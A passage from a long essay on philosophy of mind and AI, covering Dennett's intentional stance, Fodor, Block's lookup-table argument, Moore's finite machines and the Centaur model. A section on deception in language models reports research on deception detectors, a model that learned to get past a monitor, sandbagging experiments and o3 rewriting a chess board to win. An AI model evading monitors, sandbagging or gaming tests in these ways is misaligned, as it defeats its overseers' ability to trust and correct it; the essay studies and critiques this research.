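A better code goes through the dots in order and records whether each one fits the bars, with a short code for the common result and a longer one for the rare result. Information theory gives the lowest possible average cost of recording a result that has probability *p*, which is −log₂ *p* bits. (This can be less than one bit, because a code can cover many dots at once.) With 10 per cent flipped, a dot that fits costs −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.152 bits, and a flipped dot costs −log₂ 0.1, or about 3.32 bits. The total is

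810 × 0.152 + 90 × 3.32 ≈ 422 bits.

The same calculation for the other noise levels gives:

| Dots flipped | Bits for the exceptions | Bits saved out of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 730 | 170 |
| 33% | 823 | 77 |
| 50% | 900 | 0 |

The sentence about the bars adds a little length, so at 50 per cent the description is slightly longer than the plain list. By Dennett's definition that frame contains no bars, although the program that made it started with bars, as it did for the other five. So even if we know everything about the process that produced some data, the data may not contain a pattern.

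People often don't need to know the exceptions to a pattern. The description "Bars, with 25 per cent noise" is wrong about one dot in four, but it takes almost no space. Belief talk is useful in the same way. Picking out one of 30 equally likely chess moves takes 4.9 bits. If the intentional stance narrows the choice to three, it takes 1.6 bits, which saves 3.3 bits a move as long as the program keeps choosing one of the three.

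Two imperfect descriptions can also both be worth using. In Dennett's example, Jones treats a frame as simple bars with a lot of noise, while Brown has found some regularity in what Jones counts as noise. Brown is wrong only 5 per cent of the time, but each prediction takes him much more work. If Jones is wrong 33 per cent of the time, and each of them bets a pound at even odds on the colour of every dot he predicts, Jones will gain £34 per hundred bets and Brown £90. But Jones will make more money than Brown if he can place three bets in the time Brown takes to place one.

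Dennett made a stronger claim about beliefs. Suppose Jones and Brown each interpret the same woman, Ella. They agree about most of what she believes and wants, but sometimes make different predictions, perhaps even about whether she will take her own life. Each is sometimes right where the other is wrong, and each attributes his own failures to noise. Dennett thought that if neither can find anything in his failures that would improve his interpretation, there may be no deeper fact about which set of beliefs she really has.

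This is harder to accept than the claim about betting. Dennett conceded that a close look at what happened in Ella just before she acted would favour one interpretation, but said that anyone who looks that closely has left the intentional stance. That is true, but it only shows the limits of that stance. The evidence would still exist, and someone who wanted to know why Ella acted would have good reason to use it.

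In his review of *Brainchildren* in The Bactra Review, the statistician Cosma Shalizi raises a different difficulty. He and the physicist James Crutchfield proved that, of all the models that predict a process as well as its past allows, the simplest is unique, apart from some cases of probability zero. Shalizi declines to say how this affects Dennett's view. It probably doesn't undermine it, because Jones and Brown both give up some accuracy to save effort, and the proof covers only models that give up none.

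### What Dennett said about the machinery

In "Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology" (1981), Dennett separated two approaches to behaviour. One predicts it from beliefs and desires, either as ordinary people do or with a more exact theory of rational agents. The other, which he called sub-personal cognitive psychology, tries to find out how the brain or the machine produces the behaviour. Popular accounts sometimes present him as indifferent to mechanism. Mind Hacks' *Dennett on chess and artificial intelligence* (2007) attributes to him the view that a machine which can play chess is "genuinely" playing it, however different its mechanism is from a person's, and that beliefs are only theories people use to understand how a creature works. This fairly summarises his attitude to the word "genuinely", but it omits the sub-personal part of his position.

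Dennett illustrated the difference with a second set of barred frames. He scattered black dots thickly around the middle of each bar and thinly further out, which gave blurred bars. To sharpen them, he had a program repeatedly pick three dots, one above another, and give all three the colour of the majority. The results look much like the first set, although the first process began with sharp edges and then added noise, while the second produced sharp edges only at the end. A careful observer can tell the two sets apart, because the second process more often puts an edge one dot out of place. Dennett said that somebody who knows which process made a frame may still reasonably describe it as bars. In Chomsky's terms, "bars" is an observationally adequate description, which Dennett thought was enough for many purposes.

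He also proposed a way to find out which steps a mind goes through. Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the retina, but people don't see a gap there. The brain might paint in the missing region point by point, or it might conclude that the region contains more of the same. Dennett (1993), in *Back from the Drawing Board*, favoured the second answer but called the question empirical. He wrote that the way to settle it is to look for effects that depend on the brain having represented the intermediate step, not just the conclusion.

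Bela Julesz had already inferred something about how depth perception works from what people reported seeing, without examining their brains. He showed each eye a field of random dots, identical except that in one of them he had shifted a patch of dots sideways. People saw the patch at a different depth. The brain must therefore keep information about single dots until the signals from the two eyes meet, because summaries such as "more random dots over here" would give it nothing to match up. Researchers had previously assumed that the brain discards the individual dots early on and keeps only such a summary. Dennett treats what people report seeing as data that researchers must check, not as a description of the mechanism that they can trust.

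Dennett was less careful about chess in MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games*, where he discussed Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He argued that because nobody knows how Kasparov's brain chooses moves, there is not yet any evidence at all that Kasparov's methods are very unlike Deep Blue's. He was right that many people had assumed a difference without evidence, but "any evidence at all" is too strong, and *Real Patterns* itself cites some. Adriaan de Groot found that expert players remember a position from a real game very accurately after a glance, but do much worse when the same pieces are placed at random. A chess computer stores both boards equally well. De Groot's finding is about how players take in a position, not how they choose a move, but it still shows a difference in method.

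Dennett also argued that studying the machinery can leave an important fact undiscovered. *Two Black Boxes* (Dennett, 1992) describes two boxes joined by a wire. Pressing one button on box A always turns on a red light on box B, and pressing the other always turns on a green one. Scientists find that box A sends a different long string of digits each time. They trace every step in both boxes, but they can predict which light a new string will turn on only by running box B's program on it. The builders eventually explain that each box contains a large store of facts about the world, written in its own code. One button sends a true statement and the other sends a false one, which box B translates and checks. The scientists knew every detail of the mechanism but had not discovered that all the strings that turned on the red light expressed true statements.

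### The debate at Tufts

Dennett disagreed with Chomsky about what sort of machinery to expect in the mind. In March 1978 he hosted a debate on artificial intelligence at Tufts University. Chomsky and Fodor attacked the field, and Roger Schank and Terry Winograd, who had both written programs that dealt with ordinary language, defended it. Schank was trying to give computers the mass of trivial knowledge that people use to understand each other. For example, someone who hears that a man stormed out of a restaurant without paying can guess that something was wrong with the meal or the service.

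In *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence* (1988), Dennett recounts that Chomsky and Fodor began by calling the whole project a conceptual mistake. By the end, Chomsky had conceded that Schank might be right, and that people might understand conversation using hundreds or thousands of makeshift devices. But he thought this would be a shame, because psychology would then not be "interesting". He saw only two interesting outcomes. Psychology could be like physics, with a few deep laws that explain everything else, or it could have no laws at all, in which case only novelists could study the mind, and he much preferred Jane Austen to Schank. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, answered that there was a third interesting possibility, that "psychology could turn out to be like engineering".

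Dennett took Minsky's side. He argued that natural selection works like a tinkerer, so an evolved mind is likely to be a "gadget", a mixture of elegant solutions, shortcuts and improvised repairs. Philosophers cannot work out its design from first principles. They need what he called reverse engineering, which means finding out how a finished device does its job.

The story of the debate comes from Dennett, who was not a neutral witness. He retold it in almost the same words in *Chomsky Contra Darwin*, part of his 1995 book *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, so the retelling is not independent confirmation. Chomsky's published views do make the reported remarks believable. In a 1988 passage that Dennett quotes, Chomsky suggested that some features of language may reflect physical laws that apply to any brain of a certain complexity. In 1972 he had written that people could safely attribute the innate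 structures of language to natural selection only if they realised that "there is no substance to this assertion" beyond a belief in some naturalistic explanation.

Chomsky's preference has more merit than Dennett allowed. A modeller with a thousand separate devices can nearly always remove a mismatch by adjusting one of them or adding another, just as someone could keep patching the table program to imitate carrying. A theory with three laws is easier to refute, so its success counts for more. That is a reason to demand better evidence for a complicated mechanism, such as evidence from interventions on its parts, but not to expect the mind to be simple.

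### Fodor's objection

Fodor had been Chomsky's ally at Tufts, but his long argument with Dennett was about whether a belief has to be a distinct thing inside the believer. In *The Language of Thought* (1975) he argued that to have a belief is to be "in some computational relation to an internal representation". On this view, somebody who believes that the bank is shut has something like a sentence with that meaning in their brain, which helps cause them to stay at home. Dennett compared the idea to his first set of frames, because Fodor thinks that a clean pattern exists inside the head and that memory lapses, slips and other noise partly hide it from anybody who sees only the behaviour.

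Fodor's view has the advantage of explaining why we can predict people's behaviour from their beliefs. The simplest reason would be that beliefs are among the causes of that behaviour.

Dennett replied that the order in behaviour could instead come from many small processes, none of which resembles a belief. Together they can produce roughly what a rational agent would do, because natural selection or learning has favoured the arrangements that work. A bird's wing, similarly, conforms to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them. He also suggested that beliefs seem definite partly because people report them in words. Someone who has to say whether it will rain must choose a sentence, although the brain state behind it may be much less clear-cut.

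Dennett also rejected the idea that beliefs need separate representations to have effects. He asked readers to imagine a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window in New York, and the same sign in Tokyo. The sign will attract a bigger crowd where more people can read it, and changing what it says will affect the crowd more than changing the lettering. An experimenter could test both predictions by intervening. Dennett thought such tests reveal a real cause, which people can describe efficiently only by mentioning what passers-by come to believe.

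Dennett used the chess program to argue that Fodor's requirement is too strict, since the program has the belief about its queen but no representation of it. Fodor answered in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that his theory covers only beliefs that take part in a process of thinking. The program reasons from the positions of the pieces, which it does represent, and never from the thought that it should get its queen out early. The remark about the queen describes what the program's reasoning tends to produce.

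Comparing two programs makes the disagreement clearer. The first is the program that counts squares. The second instead adds a bonus to the score of any position in which its queen has moved within the first ten moves. Both bring the queen out early, and an opponent might describe them the same way. If a programmer deletes the bonus from the second program, only the queen habit disappears. Deleting the square-counting from the first also keeps the queen at home, but it changes how the program handles its bishops and rooks too. This is like Evans's test for tacit knowledge of a language, which depends on how many abilities share one internal state.

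An intervention can therefore reveal a difference between the two programs, and both Dennett and Fodor can accept this. They disagree about whether the first program has the belief. Dennett's looser use of the word is good enough for an opponent who wants to win, but Fodor's question matters more to a programmer who wants to get rid of the habit, because only the second program has a separate part to remove.

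Fodor and Dennett also disagreed about what fixes the content of a belief. A frog shoots out its tongue at flies, but also at other small dark things that move. Fodor observed that evolutionary theory does not settle whether the state of the frog's eye represents flies or small dark things. Dennett agreed in *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science* (1991), and said the same of human beings in extreme cases. Fodor looked for some further fact that would settle what the state represents, whereas Dennett thought that once everything about the frog's needs and way of life favours one interpretation, it makes no sense to suppose that the frog might really believe something else.

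### Beliefs and deception in language models

This dispute has reappeared in research on whether language models deceive people. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) side with Dennett in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They say that a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. In a footnote, they describe the rival view that a believer must have an internal structure that reflects its beliefs, and reply that such a structure might be sufficient for belief but is not necessary.

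This matters in practice to Smith and his co-authors at Google DeepMind because it affects whether deception detectors can be tested. A deception detector is a method for recognising when a model is trying to mislead someone, if possible before its behaviour reveals it. To test one, researchers need examples they already know to be deceptive or honest, and labelling those examples requires knowing what the model believes and wants.

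Behaviour alone often doesn't show whether it comes from a plan or a learned habit. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play. It may have a plan to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably just learned a habit. They also discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring some nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically. The summaries would read the same whether the model had worked out how to get past the monitor or training had given it a habit of describing some nationalities harshly.

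Smith and colleagues think that language models are harder to interpret in this way than animals. Observers can usually guess that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, and then infer its beliefs from what it does. With a language model, they are unsure of both the beliefs and the desires. What a model appears to believe also changes with the wording of the prompt, and it readily plays a part if the prompt describes one. In a plain conversation, the model only produces text, so observers have no actions to compare with its statements. Even people's beliefs can be vague. For example, someone who says they left their keycard at home may have no exact belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket.

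Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute are more critical of the intentional stance in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compare studies of "scheming", a model's covert and strategic pursuit of goals unintended by its developers, to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers had collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee who signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded and counted the signs of his own chimpanzee, Nim. He found that Nim's longest "sentence" was a repetitive 16-sign request for an orange, and that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

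Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in the work on scheming. In one experiment on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects. The model did so, which shows that it can follow instructions. In another study, researchers looked for attempts to cheat when models played chess against a strong program. Summerfield and colleagues accept the finding that OpenAI's model o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of games. But the study also counted unexpected moves as cheating because they might be meant to confuse the opponent, when they may just be bad moves.

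Dennett's own test supports much of this criticism. In the sandbagging experiment, "it follows instructions" predicts the model's wrong answers just as well as "it is hiding what it can do", and it is simpler, so the talk of hiding adds nothing. It would add something if it predicted behaviour that the simpler description missed. For example, without being told to do badly, a model might do so only when it had evidence that a high score would lead its developers to restrict it, and recover when experimenters removed that evidence. Smith and his co-authors recommend such comparisons, in which researchers change what the model has been told and see whether its actions change to match. The intentional stance misleads people mainly when they adopt it without trying a simpler description first.

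Even if researchers correctly describe a model as deceptive, a detector for deception might not work. The most common proposal is to train a probe, a simple classifier that labels a network's internal activity as honest or deceptive. A probe can succeed on new examples only if deception involves something consistent inside the network. Smith and colleagues say this can't be assumed, and they expect the simpler, habitual kinds of deception to have separate mechanisms. "It is misleading the user" might then correctly describe two models, or one model on two occasions, even though a probe trained on the first case failed on the second. Researchers can follow Dennett in deciding which examples to call deceptive, but whether the probe works depends on Fodor's question of whether anything inside the system corresponds to the description.

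## A lookup table that holds a conversation: perfect imitation without the mechanism

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine for which observing more behaviour would never settle disagreements about what goes on inside it.

Block was criticising the Turing Test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in separate rooms, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Block thought the human judge was a weak point, since programs as simple as ELIZA had fooled people. He therefore considered a stricter standard, the capacity to reply sensibly to anything a person might type, including things nobody ever types. He argued that a machine could meet even this standard without thinking.

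### Block's machine

There is a limit to how much anyone can type in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Block imagined a team of programmers listing all those in which the second party's replies make sense. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, it finds those that begin with A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. A smaller version stores a tree, with a branch for everything the judge might say at each turn but only one reply to each.

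Block's machine is the adding table on a larger scale, but it is much harder to expose because it has a reply to any question that fits into the hour, including 347 + 238, which the adding table lacks. Response times won't expose it either. McDermott (2013) points out in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* that Aunt Bertha would probably take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so he has the table store a time for each character as well as the character itself.

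Block's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The machine can reply sensibly to anything a judge types, for as long as the test lasts.
2. It does so only by finding the conversation so far in its memory and printing the next line.
3. A machine that works only in this way does not think. As Block puts it, it "has the intelligence of a toaster".
4. Therefore, the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for thought, which depends partly on how a system produces its replies.

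Most of the dispute is about the third premise. Block defends it with the example of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones seems to play brilliantly, but his games are no evidence that he is intelligent.

For the question of mechanism, we can replace that premise with the claim that people do not converse by looking up recorded conversations. If they don't, a system can match a person's replies exactly and still have a different mechanism. The claim is hard to deny. Block notes that somebody would have had to record both sides of our conversations in advance and put them into our brains, and that the experimental evidence from psychology, though crude, is overwhelmingly against the idea that we converse this way.

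One objection is that the machine fails once the test runs over an hour. Block replies that programmers could build a table for a test of any length, and that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a test lasting five hundred years. A critic might answer that people could go on for ever if they had unlimited memory and never got tired or died. Block agrees that this is probably true, but says it describes people's mental machinery and not just their behaviour. Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance also goes beyond behaviour in this way.

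### A table without authors

Block credits the machine's intelligence to its programmers, because one of them must have thought of every joke it prints. McDermott objects that nobody need have written the table's replies. Someone with a working program that modelled Aunt Bertha's mind could in principle run it on every possible series of remarks, store the replies and delete the program. McDermott regards the table as an optimised version of the program, and concludes that nobody can simply dismiss the possibility that it is intelligent. He argues that any program that runs for only an hour has a finite number of possible states, and that a program modelling a person would almost certainly never return to an earlier one, so a diagram of its states, with an arrow for each remark, would be a tree like Block's.

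That is correct if one compares the systems a whole state at a time, and by that comparison the tree and the program can even be strongly equivalent. But they differ in what their states are made of. The program might store the name of Bertha's sister in one place and use it in every conversation about her, so changing it there would change all those conversations. In the tree, the name appears separately in an enormous number of replies, and changing one does not affect the others. Evans's two speakers differed in the same way, one having 21 rules and the other a hundred. So whether or not the table is intelligent, it lacks the mechanism of the program that produced it.

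### How large the table would be

Even a conversation of 100 words, drawn from a vocabulary of 20,000, allows a huge number of sequences:

20,000¹⁰⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁴³⁰.

By comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of the sequences are gibberish, but leaving out the gibberish doesn't help enough. Block considered an hour's test of 100 sentences, each 20 words long, and assumed ("utterly arbitrarily") that only 10¹⁵ such sentences are meaningful. That still gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. McDermott estimated that the judge could type about 10³⁶⁷ different things in a single turn of up to 500 characters, even if limited mostly to common words. He put the whole tree, with 50 exchanges, at about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ nodes. (His own figures give 10¹⁸³⁵⁰, which is no easier to build.)

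Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a Turing test a lookup table could pass if it filled the universe. He allowed one bit of storage for every Planck volume, a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres wide, which gives about 5 × 10¹⁸³ bits. People speak about 200 words a minute. Because the earlier words make the next one partly predictable, he counted only 5 bits per word, or 16.7 bits a second. Each extra second of conversation multiplies the size of the table by 2^16.7, or about 100,000, so the table fills the universe after 37 seconds. A universe ten times as wide would add only 0.6 seconds.

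The true limit is lower because signals take time to cross the memory. If the machine has to fetch its replies before the test is over, the limit falls to about 27 seconds. For a machine with a radius of one mile that stores a terabit in each cubic centimetre, the limit is less than 6 seconds.

Block didn't think his argument required the machine to be physically possible. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and he thought one imaginable counterexample was enough to refute it. He also suggested that physics might allow such a machine if matter somewhere is infinitely divisible, or that programmers might shrink it by restricting the test to Basic English, which has 850 words. But that restriction still leaves about 10²⁹³ sequences of 100 words.

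### What its size shows about the mechanism

A system of ordinary size that can converse for an hour, whatever the other person says, cannot have a separate entry for every possible conversation. It must reuse some of its parts across many conversations. It therefore compresses the table, much as a short description compresses the data in Dennett's test for a real pattern.

Dennett raised this objection in 1978, when responding to Block's paper at a conference. He proposed calling a system intelligent if it replies sensibly using a method whose resource demands don't multiply with every extra step. Block correctly answered that this gives up the claim that behaviour is enough, because the method is internal. A judge can't learn a machine's size from its replies, so good conversation is evidence against a lookup table only if the judge also knows how big the machine is, or how big any machine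 could be.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that Block's machine is logically possible but argues that this makes no practical difference, assuming only very weak limits on what could physically exist. He compares the Turing test to an interactive proof in computer science, in which a questioner who can't check everything asks unpredictable questions until the chance of a successful bluff is negligible. Suppose a machine has stored answers to 90 per cent of the questions a judge might ask, and the judge picks 50 at random. The chance that it has answers to all 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 1 in 200.

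Dennett had defended Turing's test in a similar way in "Can Machines Think?" (1985), calling it "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking". He proposed testing whether a city is great by checking whether a visitor on a randomly chosen day can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a particular French fish dish for lunch. A small town could cheat by hiring musicians, players and a cook and renting a painting, but a city that passes without cheating will almost certainly have a great deal else to offer. Dennett thought unrestricted conversation was a good test because a system that did well in it would likewise have to be able to do many other things.

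How well prepared replies can imitate conversation depends on what the judge asks. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, discusses later work in which Dennett distinguished friendly conversation from aggressive probing. Small talk uses a narrow range of remarks, so a modest stock of prepared replies covers much of it. Rapaport reports that people still disagree about whether language models have passed tests of this kind, and whether any that passed did so in the right way. Language models are certainly far too small to be Block's table.

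But ruling out the table still leaves more than one possible mechanism. One program can add 47 and 38 by counting up 38 times from 47, and another can do it by carrying digits. Both programs take equally little space and give the same sums. Block made a similar point about conversation by imagining Martians who talk just as people do but reason differently. A speaker could draw inferences by applying rules directly to English sentences, or by first translating them into an artificial language with a clearer logical structure, which needs simpler rules. Both methods are compact, and Block thought it would be chauvinism to call the Martians unintelligent because they used the method people don't.

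Even a test of everything a person can do wouldn't show that a model explains how the mind works. Harnad (2012), in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, argues that a robot that passed such a test for a lifetime would fully explain those abilities, whatever was inside it. He is right that explaining how the brain works would take a model that also resembles the brain, but his claim about abilities is too generous. Block argued that programmers could in principle extend his table to cover sights, sounds and movements, so a robot that ran on it would pass Harnad's test. The robot would show that the abilities are possible, but it would explain only how to produce them by looking up responses.

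### Testing machines with a limited number of states

Block supposed that his machine never fails. For some simpler machines, testing can prove that two of them will always agree. In "Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines" (1956), the mathematician Edward F. Moore studied machines with a finite number of internal states. The current state determines the machine's output, and the current state and the next input together determine the next state. If two such machines, with *m* and *n* states, start in known states and ever give different outputs, they will do so on some sequence of at most *m* + *n* − 2 inputs.

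The proof works by sorting all *m* + *n* states into groups:

1. Put states together if they give the same report. If this makes only one group, the machines can never differ, so suppose there are at least two.
2. Split any group in which the same input takes different members to different groups.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

After *k* rounds of splitting, two states are in the same group only if no sequence of up to *k* inputs would reveal a difference between them. Every round that changes anything adds at least one group. The splitting starts with at least two groups and can never produce more than *m* + *n*, so it must stop within *m* + *n* − 2 rounds. If the two starting states are still in the same group then, the machines will always give the same outputs for the same inputs.

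Two counters each have one button and a display. The first has three states, 0, 1 and 2, and each press moves it to the next, or from 2 back to 0. It displays its state, which is the number of presses modulo 3 (the remainder after dividing by 3). The second has six states and counts presses modulo 6, but it displays that count modulo 3.

| Presses | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
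| State of the first counter | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| State of the second counter | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Display on both | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Here *m* + *n* − 2 is 7. The displays agree from the start through seven presses, so they will agree after any number of presses.

Even this perfect agreement does not show which counter is which. In the second counter, states 0 and 3 give the same display now and after any further presses, as do states 1 and 4, and states 2 and 5. Merging each pair turns the six-state second counter into the three-state first counter. Every finite machine has a smallest equivalent, unique apart from the names of its states, and that is all anyone can recover from the displays.

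An engineer can tell the counters apart by interfering with them. If the step back to 0 jams, the first counter sticks in state 2 and goes wrong on the third press, while the second sticks in state 5 and stays correct until the sixth. Whether they have the same mechanism depends on how much detail the description includes. The second counter counts modulo 3 if one ignores the distinction between 0 and 3, but the first has too few states to count modulo 6.

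McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, describe a system only by the probabilities of its outputs given its inputs, leaving out its internal states. They prove that if a system's behaviour is not random, it is the single best behaviour for some combination of goal and environment, and in general for many. So knowing everything a system would do need not reveal what it was trying to achieve, which is consistent with Dennett's view that rival interpretations can fit the same behaviour.

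Moore's bound has little practical use for anything as complicated as a computer. A device with only 1,000 bits of memory can have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) states, so two such devices might agree for that many inputs before they differed. With more than one button, a tester would also have to try different sequences of presses, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length.

### A counter that fails after 1,000 presses

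The bound also depends on knowing how many states a machine could have. Moore proved that for any experiment, however long, some other machine would give the same results but behave differently later.

Suppose a third counter displays the right remainder for 1,000 presses, then shows 0 forever. The mistake appears on the 1,001st press, when the display should be 2. But a tester who believed that the counter had at most six states would have stopped after seven presses and declared it equivalent to the first counter. It needs 1,002 states, one for each total from 0 to 1,000 and one for afterwards. With that number in the formula, the tester would have to allow up to 1,003 presses, enough to catch the mistake.

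The mistake could be much smaller. A counter that was wrong only on the 1,001st press would match the first counter on 99.9999 per cent of a million presses. It would still have to keep track of the total in some form to single out that press, and the first counter never does this. Rival explanations of a trained neural network can also agree on every input that anyone has tried.

Testing a machine on random inputs can put an upper limit on its likely failure rate, but can't show how it works. If a machine gives no wrong answers to 1,000 questions drawn independently at random, a tester can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than 0.3 per cent of such questions. Any failures might be scattered errors, or they might all come from a separate routine that takes over in one rare situation.

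A late failure doesn't prove that a counter was keeping a total. A three-state counter with a worn contact might also break on the 1,001st press and show 0 from then on. Both counters would show the same displays throughout, but anyone who opened them after ten presses would find the number 10 stored only in the one that keeps a total.

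## Centaur: a language model that predicts people in 160 experiments

Centaur is a working model that predicts what people choose in psychology experiments, unlike Block's conversation table, which nobody could build, and Moore's counters, which do too little to resemble a person. Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025) as a step towards a single theory of the human mind. Other cognitive scientists accept that it predicts well but deny that it explains anything about how people think.

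### How Centaur was built

Binz and colleagues first assembled a dataset called Psych-101, which contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. They wrote out each participant's whole session as text, beginning with the instructions. In one of their published examples, a participant chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, B and C. The participant presses C and loses 8 points, presses B and gets nothing, then presses B again and gets 1 point. In another, the participant sees the words "tablet", "fox" and "vent" and picks the odd one out.

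They then took Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters from the company Meta, and trained it further on these transcripts, which is called fine-tuning. They left Llama's own parameters alone and added a few new ones to each layer. Where a layer of Llama multiplies its input X by a matrix W, the same layer of Centaur computes

XW + αXL₁L₂,

and training adjusts only the two thin matrices L₁ and L₂. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers, but L₁ and L₂ together contain only 131,072, because they meet in a dimension of size 8. Over the whole network, the new parameters come to 0.15 per cent of the old ones.

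During training, only the tokens that recorded a participant's response counted towards the error, so Centaur learned to predict choices rather than the wording of the instructions. It went through the dataset once, which took about five days on one graphics processor.

### How well it predicts people

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They measured fit by the negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −ln *p* over all the choices, where *p* is the probability the model gave to what the person did. The value of −ln *p* is 0.22 for a choice the model gave a probability of 80 per cent, and 3.00 for one it gave 5 per cent. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gives two options equal probability scores ln 2, or 0.69.

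For comparison, they used Llama without the fine-tuning and 14 cognitive and statistical models, each designed for a particular kind of task.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

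A model would score 0.44 if it gave every choice people actually made a probability of 64 per cent. The corresponding figure for the cognitive models is 57 per cent. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments where there was one to compare.

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on the two-step task with a new story. In the usual version, participants choose a spaceship, which usually flies to one planet but sometimes to another, and then ask an alien there for treasure. Psych-101 includes that version, but the new one has magic carpets. The researchers also left all studies of logical reasoning out of the training data so that they could test Centaur on one.

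The comparison somewhat favours Centaur. Binz and colleagues fitted each cognitive model with one set of parameters for all participants, whereas Centaur's input includes everything the participant has done so far, so it can adapt to that person's habits. In the test with three slot machines, the cognitive model used parameters fitted to a task with two, while Centaur had also trained on tasks with more than three. These differences don't explain all of Centaur's advantage, but a cognitive model that adapted to each person would probably come closer to Centaur's performance.

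Predicting someone's next choice from their real earlier choices is easier than imitating a whole session, because the model's mistakes can't build up. Binz and colleagues therefore also had Centaur play alone, feeding its own choices back to it. In a task with two slot machines, it averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8. In the two-step task, the simulated players varied in the same way as human players. Some learned only which spaceship had led to rewards, some worked out where each spaceship usually went, and others mixed the two methods.

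### What its authors claimed

The claims about Centaur changed between the 2024 preprint, *Centaur: A foundation model of human cognition*, and the *Nature* paper. According to *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025), the preprint presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition. The published abstract says that a model which predicts behaviour in many settings is a first step towards a unified theory, and the conclusion leaves the task of turning Centaur into such a theory to future research. Helmholtz Munich, the research centre where Binz works, issued a bolder press release titled *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*.

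Both versions also claim that fine-tuning made Centaur's internal states "more aligned with human neural activity". The main evidence comes from brain scans of 94 people who each made 300 choices in the two-step task. For every participant and brain region, Binz and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted the region's activity from Centaur's internal states, then tested it on scans they had held back. Centaur's states predicted the activity better than Llama's at every layer they compared, and much better than a conventional cognitive model did. In a second test, on scans of five people reading 1,000 short sentences, the benefit of fine-tuning was barely significant with the layers pooled (p = 0.045) and not significant in any single layer.

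Orr and colleagues object that such a regression may detect only what any system must keep track of to do the task. When the adding programs add 47 and 38, for example, the table program stores 47 as a row number and the carrying program stores it as the first number to be added. A regression could predict one program's memory perfectly from the other's, although the programs add in different ways. The brain data do show that Centaur's states contain information that is also in people's brains. To show that Centaur and people share a procedure, the match would have to extend to intermediate steps that only some procedures need.

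### Fit without a theory

O'Grady (2025) reported in *Science* that several cognitive scientists doubted whether Centaur mimics human thinking (*Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*). Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) praised Psych-101 as a resource for training and testing models but rejected the larger claims about Centaur (*Centaur: A model without a theory*).

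A common complaint is that Centaur rules nothing out. Orr and colleagues point out that no serious theory of cognition allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, or long lists to be recalled better than short ones. They say that Centaur could reproduce either pattern, and cite Bowers and his co-authors for tests of such cases. They compare Centaur with ACT-R and Soar, two long-established cognitive architectures. A cognitive architecture is a program that specifies the mind's memories and basic operations, which researchers use to build models of particular tasks. It cannot produce certain kinds of data whatever task it is given, so it can explain why people don't produce them either. Chomsky also wanted theories of language to rule out what people can't do, and objected that language models can learn languages no child could.

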